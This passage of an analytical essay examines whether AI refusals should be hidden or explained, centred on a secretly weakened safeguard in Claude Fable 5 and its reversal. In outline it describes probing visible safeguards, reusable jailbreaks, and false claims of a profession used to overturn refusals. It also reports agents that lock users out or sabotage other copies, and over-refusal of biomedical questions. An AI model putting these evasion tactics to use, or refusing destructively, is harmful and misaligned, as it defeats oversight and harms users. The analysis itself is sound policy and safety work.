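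The secrecy also gave other users a reason to doubt their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of ordinary answers are poor and that every weakened answer is poor. The safeguard would then account for only about 0.6% of poor answers across all traffic, but about 69% in an organisation where it affected 10% of requests. Someone working on AI who got a bad answer could not tell which situation they were in.

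The safeguard may not have broken Anthropic's own constitution. The rule against sandbagging covers what Claude does intentionally, and here the company was weakening the answers from outside the model, possibly without the model knowing. But users still got what the rule is meant to prevent, a worse answer that looked like the model's best.

#### The objections and the reversal

Within hours, researchers objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist,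 worried about its effect on medical research that depends on AI.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Howard proposed instead that the company with the top model stop using it for frontier research while others keep their access.

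On June 10, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the safeguard secret and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card the next day. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers who use the API receive a reason. This change moved the safeguard from the bottom of the scale, past the bare refusal, to a named category.

This addressed the complaints about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison welcomed the change but said dropping the restriction altogether would be much better. Mowshowitz disagreed about dropping it, arguing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that the serious mistake was hiding it.

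Anthropic gave different reasons to different audiences. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It also told Fortune that it wanted to protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. In the developer documentation, the `frontier_llm` category refers to commercial terms that forbid using Claude to build competing models. All three reasons could be true, but a developer who receives the category learns only which rule applied, and could easily mistake a safety measure for a commercial one, or the reverse.

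### Why Anthropic expected visibility to cost more false refusals

Anthropic's developer team explained the original decision in a statement that Willison reproduces. The team said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that set off the safeguard).

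The argument depends on what people can learn from a block. If they can see when a safeguard triggers, they can try different requests until they find what it lets through. To guard against this, the company has to block more than the requests it is worried about, including some harmless ones. If nobody can see the safeguard trigger, its limits are harder to find, so the company can block fewer extra requests.

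Making a safeguard even slightly wider can produce many mistakes when its target is rare. Out of a million requests, the hidden safeguard would have affected about 300. Suppose all 300 were correct, and a wider, visible version also blocked one in a thousand of the remaining requests. It would add about 1,000 false positives, so roughly 77% of its blocks would be mistakes.

The reasoning is plausible, and the attack that Davies and colleagues describe shows that one visible signal per request can be enough to defeat a strong classifier. But the reasoning applies to any visible refusal, since even one without an explanation would have exposed the safeguard to probing. Naming the category in the refusal might help an attacker a little more, though Anthropic didn't address that in its statement.

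Hiding the safeguard to keep false positives low also had a weakness, because users who don't know that a safeguard has affected them can't report the mistake. Anthropic could review the requests itself, but without the complaints that usually help a company find such errors. Nobody outside the company could check its estimate of "very few".

When Anthropic apologised, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised system card, it said it had prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would work on precision later. The company had first given up visibility to get speed and precision, but after the reversal it accepted lower precision instead.

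### What later data show

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the frontier-development safeguard before and after the change. In its revised section on the safeguard, the company describes the classifiers as narrow and says they should not affect the vast majority of AI development, but it gives no new figure to compare with the earlier 0.03%. False refusals may have risen as predicted, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much, and it includes no figures on circumvention.

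Anthropic has said more about its cybersecurity classifiers, which were visible from the start. By September 2026, the classifiers for Fable 5.1 caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

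This suggests that a company can make a visible safeguard more precise over a few months without an obvious collapse in its protection. But part of the improvement came from a policy change that lets all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of visibility, because both versions of the safeguard were visible.

Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused many biomedical questions in July, which fits Anthropic's claim that visible safeguards need a wide margin. But biology may need a wide margin for other reasons, such as the severity of the possible harm. A fair test would apply the hidden and visible versions of the frontier-development safeguard to the same sample of past requests and have outside reviewers judge which requests each version caught by mistake. Anthropic could run that test without hiding anything from users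 again. Measuring circumvention would be harder, because it depends on how attackers respond to what they see.

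## Should refusals be kept opaque?

Nathan Lambert was appalled by the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 but accepted its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called those filters frustrating but well within Anthropic's power. A company can hide four things about a refusal, and an argument for hiding one may not justify hiding the others.

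| What the company hides | What an attacker loses | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| That it refused | A clear sign that the attempt failed | Any warning that the answer is deficient |
| The category | Confirmation of which subject the system recognised | The first clue to a misunderstanding |
| The specific reason | A suggestion of what to change | A suggestion of what to correct |
| The chain of thought | The rule, the doubts and any near misses | A way to check the stated reason |

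Kaneko and Baldwin's results, for example, support hiding the full chain of thought but don't show whether a refusal should name its category. Anthropic's worry about probing is a reason to hide that a refusal happened, not to hide its category.

### Why a company might hide more

The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (June 2026) criticises Anthropic's policy but first makes the best case for it. A visible block gives an automated attack clear feedback, whereas a slightly worse answer or code with a subtle bug is much harder to grade.

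The post also raises the question of why Anthropic used visible blocks for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage, if silent weakening resists attackers better. Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust takes time, which suggests that it used silent weakening as a temporary substitute for a stronger classifier.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether secrecy would work even temporarily. One expected a capable state to study the model's answers for a few hours, learn to recognise the weakened ones and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. Neither offered evidence, but who is right probably depends on the task. An attacker can easily test whether code runs faster, but not whether a research plan is as good as it could have been. Secrecy should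 therefore work best where quality is hard to measure, which is also where honest users are least likely to notice that an answer has been weakened.

Another argument for opacity is that people exploit the measures they are judged by. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, generally favour transparency but accept this point. Developers often train and restrict AI systems using scores that stand in for what they want, and publishing a score can make it easier to game. If a company disclosed a request's harm score and the threshold for refusal, users could reword the request until it scored just below the threshold. Hall and colleagues see no good parallel for this problem in computer security.

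Finally, a hidden safeguard may affect fewer honest users, as Anthropic argued for Fable 5. But the total harm from its mistakes matters more than their number. If a visible safeguard wrongly blocks 1,000 requests and each user loses two minutes switching to another model, honest users lose 2,000 minutes. If a hidden one wrongly weakens only 50 answers but each user loses two hours working from a bad answer, they lose 6,000. With these invented figures, the hidden safeguard wastes less of their time only if it makes fewer than 17 mistakes. This comparison also leaves out the harm to everyone else who has to wonder whether an answer was weakened.

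### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. This later became a general principle of computer security, which Hall and colleagues apply to AI. They concede that hiding a design can help, since attackers must first figure it out. But a company that relies on secrecy as its main protection can overestimate its security, and it shuts out people who would find and report its mistakes.

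Their main example is anonymised data. Organisations once published sensitive datasets after removing names, trusting that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then identified people in data from AOL and Netflix, and organisations became more careful about what they released. These public attacks on a known method exposed a weakness that the organisations had not taken seriously.

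The best reply is that Kerckhoffs allowed for one secret, the key. An army can let the enemy learn how its cipher works because security depends on a short random key, which the army can replace if someone steals it. A trained refusal has no such key. The boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers is spread across billions of numbers, and a jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on every other copy. If people learn where that boundary lies, the company can't simply replace it.

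This is a real difference, but it doesn't make secrecy a good substitute. A company that relies on keeping the boundary secret reveals a little of it with every visible answer or refusal, and an attacker with enough attempts can learn the rest without reading any reasons.

Developers could also try to create something closer to a key by varying how refusals work inside each deployment of a model. Vörös, who works for the security company Sophos, proposes this in *Locking it down*, comparing reusable jailbreaks to the tables of precomputed passwords that attackers use against many websites at once. Websites defend themselves by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before storing it. Varying refusals could similarly stop an attacker from reusing a jailbreak prepared elsewhere, but is less likely to stop one who can practise on the altered model.

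Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the design of a system, so it is a better argument for publishing safety rules and test results than for explaining each refusal. It also implies that a safeguard was already weak if telling users why the model refused is enough to defeat it.

### When does knowing a rule help people evade it?

Banks, employers and governments have long argued that people would game their decisions if they knew how those decisions were made. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) examines this argument as it applies to algorithms and finds that gaming is possible in fewer situations than these organisations imply.

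Gaming is possible because algorithms use proxies, measurable facts that stand in for what the decision maker wants to know. If an algorithm treats a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling, a smuggler who learns this can book two weeks ahead by credit card. But if late booking and untraceable payment help the smuggling business, the smuggler gives up those advantages by switching. People can't change some proxies, such as height. An employer who prefers tall people for stacking shelves can tell a short applicant so without risk of gaming, and the applicant can then dispute whether height matters.

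We can summarise the choice facing someone who wants to evade a rule as

*pv* > *c*

where *v* is the value of a favourable decision, *p* is the chance that a change will obtain it, and *c* is the cost of making the change. A person will try when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Disclosure can raise *p* by showing people what to change, but it can't make an expensive change cheap.

Cofone and Strandburg's reassuring conclusion applies only partly to chatbots, because users can reword a request with almost no effort. They also expect little trouble from false information, because a bank can check an applicant's income with someone else. A chatbot usually has only the user's word. They argue that complex algorithms are hard to game because people would have to change many features together. Language models are complex, but someone who can try hundreds of times doesn't need to understand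 how they work.

When attempts take this little effort, giving a reason for a refusal affects how long an attacker takes more than whether they start. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker needs 20 on average. A reason that doubles the chance cuts this to 10, which makes little difference to a determined person who spends a minute on each. The reason matters more if the company suspends the account after five attempts, because it raises the chance of success before suspension from about 23% to 41%.

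Disclosure can also lead people to comply. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, someone who learns that lenders look at late payments starts paying on time and becomes a better borrower. Similarly, someone who asks for a fake customer testimonial and learns that the invented customer is the problem might ask for an honest advertisement instead. Others use what they learn to correct an error, as the person with the balloon question would.

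Cofone and Strandburg also describe a case where a lie corrects an error. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will be violent, but its algorithm predicts arrest for any crime. A non-violent prisoner who conceals a drug addiction from the algorithm gets the decision the board would have wanted. Similarly, a parent might claim to be a nurse to learn which medicines are most dangerous to a toddler. The outcome is good, but a poisoner could tell the same lie, so a refusal that such a claim can overturn is weak whether or not the company explains it.

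As with the email provider's fraud filter, disclosing the reason for a refusal encourages compliance when people can get around that reason only by giving up the harmful purpose. It encourages evasion when replacing a word or claiming a profession is enough.

Mathematical models of strategic behaviour don't settle how often each happens. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from making its algorithm transparent, even though users respond strategically. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, reaches the opposite conclusion for algorithms that learn from consumers who adapt to them. In that model, an algorithm learns the best policy and maximises long-run profit if consumers can't see its inputs, but not if it is transparent. Both results can be correct because the models make different assumptions. Neither result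 is much help with refusals, where a mistake may mainly harm someone other than the firm or the user.

Companies behave strategically too. A company worried about gaming can keep its rule secret or build one that is harder to game, and secrecy is often cheaper. In a later article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg argue that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behaviour. They propose basing disclosure duties on how accurate an algorithm's proxies are and how its errors are distributed. For example, a company would have to disclose more about a safeguard that often blocks medical students than about one that rarely makes mistakes.

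However, inaccurate safeguards are often also the easiest to evade, so this test could require the most disclosure in the cases where it would do the most harm. It therefore matters who receives the information. An auditor can learn that certain harmless words trigger a classifier, and press the company to fix it, without the company revealing those words to every user.

### What honest users and outside evaluators need

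Users can work around a block they see but can't detect a silent reduction in quality, as mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. This is a strong objection to hiding that a refusal happened, but a weaker one to refusing without explanation, because the user still knows to look elsewhere.

One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described an experience that partly supports hiding safeguards. The reader was working on suspected mathematical errors in a machine-learning paper when Fable 5 passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had made the safeguard visible by then, but the answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. A hidden switch to a weaker model may therefore sometimes do the user little harm. However, Opus 4.8 answered as it normally would, whereas the original safeguard would have deliberately limited the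 answer. The reader also knew which model had produced the result and could take that into account when deciding whether to trust it.

The post also raises the worry that a company could gradually widen a hidden safeguard without anyone outside noticing. Users might see the model getting worse at some tasks, but they couldn't tell whether the company had widened the safeguard or changed something else.

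#### Outside tests of a model

Hidden changes can also spoil outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded this in a separate log, so the evaluators could compare Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it completed alone and on all the tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 helped.

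Suppose instead that a hidden safeguard had weakened the answers on 35% of the tasks, cutting the success rate on those from 80% to 50%. The evaluators would have measured an overall rate of

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 50% = 69.5%

and had no way to tell a restricted model from a less capable one. In a test for dangerous abilities, this mistake could be serious. The model would look safer than it was, and anyone who got around the safeguard would have access to the full ability.

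A company could give evaluators its logs, or an unrestricted model, in confidence. This would solve the problem for evaluators it chooses to work with, but not for independent researchers who test the product as ordinary customers, and they are often the ones who check the company's claims.

#### Who can see what a model suppresses?

Companies and governments can use the same techniques to prevent harm and to suppress opinions. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, discusses an article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel and warns that as AI gets better at refusing to do harm, it will also get better at stifling ideas. Some of those ideas may endanger only the people who write the rules. If refusals are hidden, outsiders can't even count them.

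But explaining a single refusal may do little for accountability. If a model refused to criticise a politician and the explanation was a general concern about respect, the user couldn't check whether that was the real reason. Guillaud also points out that the reasoning a model displays is itself only a sequence of predicted words. Researchers can detect political bias more reliably by sending many matched requests and comparing the refusal rates. They need to see which requests the model refuses, but they don't need its explanations. Accountability is therefore a strong argument against hidden safeguards and for giving researchers access, but only a modest one for detailed explanations.

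### Misleading replies

The decoys that Zhao and colleagues propose go further than withholding information, because they are meant to make someone believe something false. Security teams already do this with honeypots, fake computer systems that attract intruders and waste their time. Few people object, since honest users have little reason to enter one. A chatbot's decoys, however, appear in the same interface that everyone uses, and the detector that triggers them can mistake an honest user for an attacker.

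Even a good detector would send many decoys to the wrong people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are malicious, and the detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. About 5,000 decoys would go to honest users, roughly 85% of all recipients. These decoys could be dangerous, whereas mistaken refusals would be annoying. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products they must never mix could be wrongly flagged as a poisoner, receive a plausible but false answer, and act on it.

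Defenders of decoys can fairly answer that a person seeking help with a serious crime has no right to a truthful reply. They could also propose reserving decoys for accounts with a long record of flagged attempts, which would greatly improve the ratio of malicious to innocent recipients. But this group would still include safety researchers and people who share an account. The company could avoid secrecy about the policy by announcing that it sometimes uses decoys, but then every user who got a strange answer would have a reason to distrust it.

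D-Judge rewrites replies to mislead the automated scorers that attackers use, while keeping the replies' meaning for human readers. It is much easier to justify, because an honest user still learns when the model has refused. The main problem is that many studies of model safety also use automated scorers, and they could rate a defended model as more harmful than it is. Exempting registered evaluators would help, but it would have the same drawback for independent researchers.

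#### Stop and notify

*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 26, 2026) argues that a refusal should never work against the user. The post is about AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Its examples include an agent that locks someone out of their own system and one that leaves notes to stop other copies from finishing a task. In hadad's view, a system that declines should stop and tell the user, either with a notice from a safeguard or with an ordinary refusal. The company may then ban the account or, in severe cases, inform the authorities, but the agent should not make that decision.

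hadad gives several reasons. A model that learns to sabotage people when it disapproves of them may not confine this to the cases its developers had in mind. Businesses won't tolerate a product that might cause an outage, so careful companies could lose customers to careless ones. A false alarm could also do great harm, for example if an agent doing routine maintenance locked a hospital's medical records. Meanwhile, real criminals can run the agent in an isolated environment where it can't interfere with anything important.

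The most convincing argument is that someone else can trigger the refusal. An attacker who plants an incriminating file on a person's computer could get the agent to lock that person out. This argument doesn't depend on predicting how a model's values will develop, which hadad offers no experiment to support. It also applies to decoys, although hadad doesn't discuss them. If an attacker hid alarming text in a document, an honest user who asked for a summary might get a false one and rely on it. With a visible refusal, the user would lose only the summary.

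hadad also objects to safeguards that respond to planted instructions by switching to a weaker model, since that model may be easier for the attacker to manipulate. For agents, then, stopping can be safer than switching models, even if the company announces the switch. But a refusal without an explanation meets hadad's standard, which requires the system to tell users that it has stopped but not to explain why.

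### Does European law require a reason?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or store other people's information. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they impose certain listed restrictions because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This would cover a chatbot's refusal only if the chatbot is a hosting service and the refusal is one of the listed restrictions.

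The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million such users in the six months to the end of September.

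This doesn't settle the matter, because the DSA doesn't clearly say whether search engines are hosting services. In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are. They argue that ChatGPT also hosts what its users provide, including the prompts OpenAI stores so that users can continue a conversation and the customised versions, called custom GPTs, that some users build and publish. Lorente and Gardhouse also report the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a language model isn't a hosting service because the model, not the user, produces the text. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo similarly note that the user supplies only the prompt, though they see practical benefits in applying the DSA anyway.

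Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 does not clearly apply to refusals. It covers removing, hiding or demoting information that a user provided, and a refused prompt normally stays visible in the conversation. The best argument for including refusals is that Article 17 also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", and declining to answer a prompt might count as a partial suspension. But this stretches the wording, since the service remains available for the next question. Article 17 applies much more clearly if OpenAI removes a custom GPT that a user has published.

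OpenAI accepts reports of illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, which sets another duty for hosting services. This suggests that OpenAI treats at least part of ChatGPT as a hosting service, but its DSA page doesn't mention giving reasons for a model's refusals. Article 14, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires intermediary services in general to describe in their terms any restrictions on information that users provide, but not to explain individual decisions.

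The DSA therefore probably doesn't require OpenAI to explain an ordinary refusal, although no court appears to have decided the question. The new classification may do more for accountability through other duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes duties that begin in January 2027, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for approved researchers. These clearly cover search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment could also cover the chat function as a related system. If it does, auditors and researchers could study patterns of refusal that no individual user can see.

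Experience with social media suggests that a legal duty to give reasons isn't enough. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, complained about YouTube's explanations under Article 17. It argued that users who don't get enough information can do little to challenge a mistaken decision. A chatbot company could likewise satisfy a loosely enforced duty with a stock phrase.

### Between silence and full disclosure

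Companies can give a partial explanation for a refusal. Cofone and Strandburg point out that banks tell applicants which facts affect a credit decision without revealing how much weight each one has. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to name the category of a refusal without giving details. This is enough to clear up the balloon misunderstanding, but it helps much less when the request really does belong to the category. A security engineer who learns that a block concerns cybersecurity still doesn't know what to do next, so naming the category works best when the company also offers an appeal or suggests another model to try.

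A company could also keep most of the benefit of a specific reason, and avoid most of its risk, by explaining the harm a request might cause but not how the model detected it. An attacker who reads that the model took "blow up" to mean an explosion learns which phrase to avoid. If the explanation is only that the model understood the question as a request to cause an explosion, an honest user can still correct it, while someone who wants an explosion learns nothing useful.

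Under this proposal, if the model refused because of a superficial feature of the request, an explanation about harm would be misleading about the cause, even if it sounded sensible. The model can avoid this by describing how it interpreted the request without claiming to know what triggered the refusal. Details about triggers could go to auditors and outside researchers. Hall and colleagues describe a similar practice in computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the problem before telling the public.

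Finally, companies could give fuller reasons to users whose identity or profession they have checked. Chatbots are easier to game than banks because users can claim any profession without proof, and verification addresses this weakness. It also discourages misuse, since a person who loses a verified account can't easily open another. But verification requires people to give up some privacy, and it excludes those without formal credentials, such as students and amateur researchers. Criminals can also steal or buy verified accounts. Many verified professionals need the information itself more than a better explanation of a refusal. If a hospital pharmacist has a legitimate reason to ask about lethal doses, the company should usually provide the answer.
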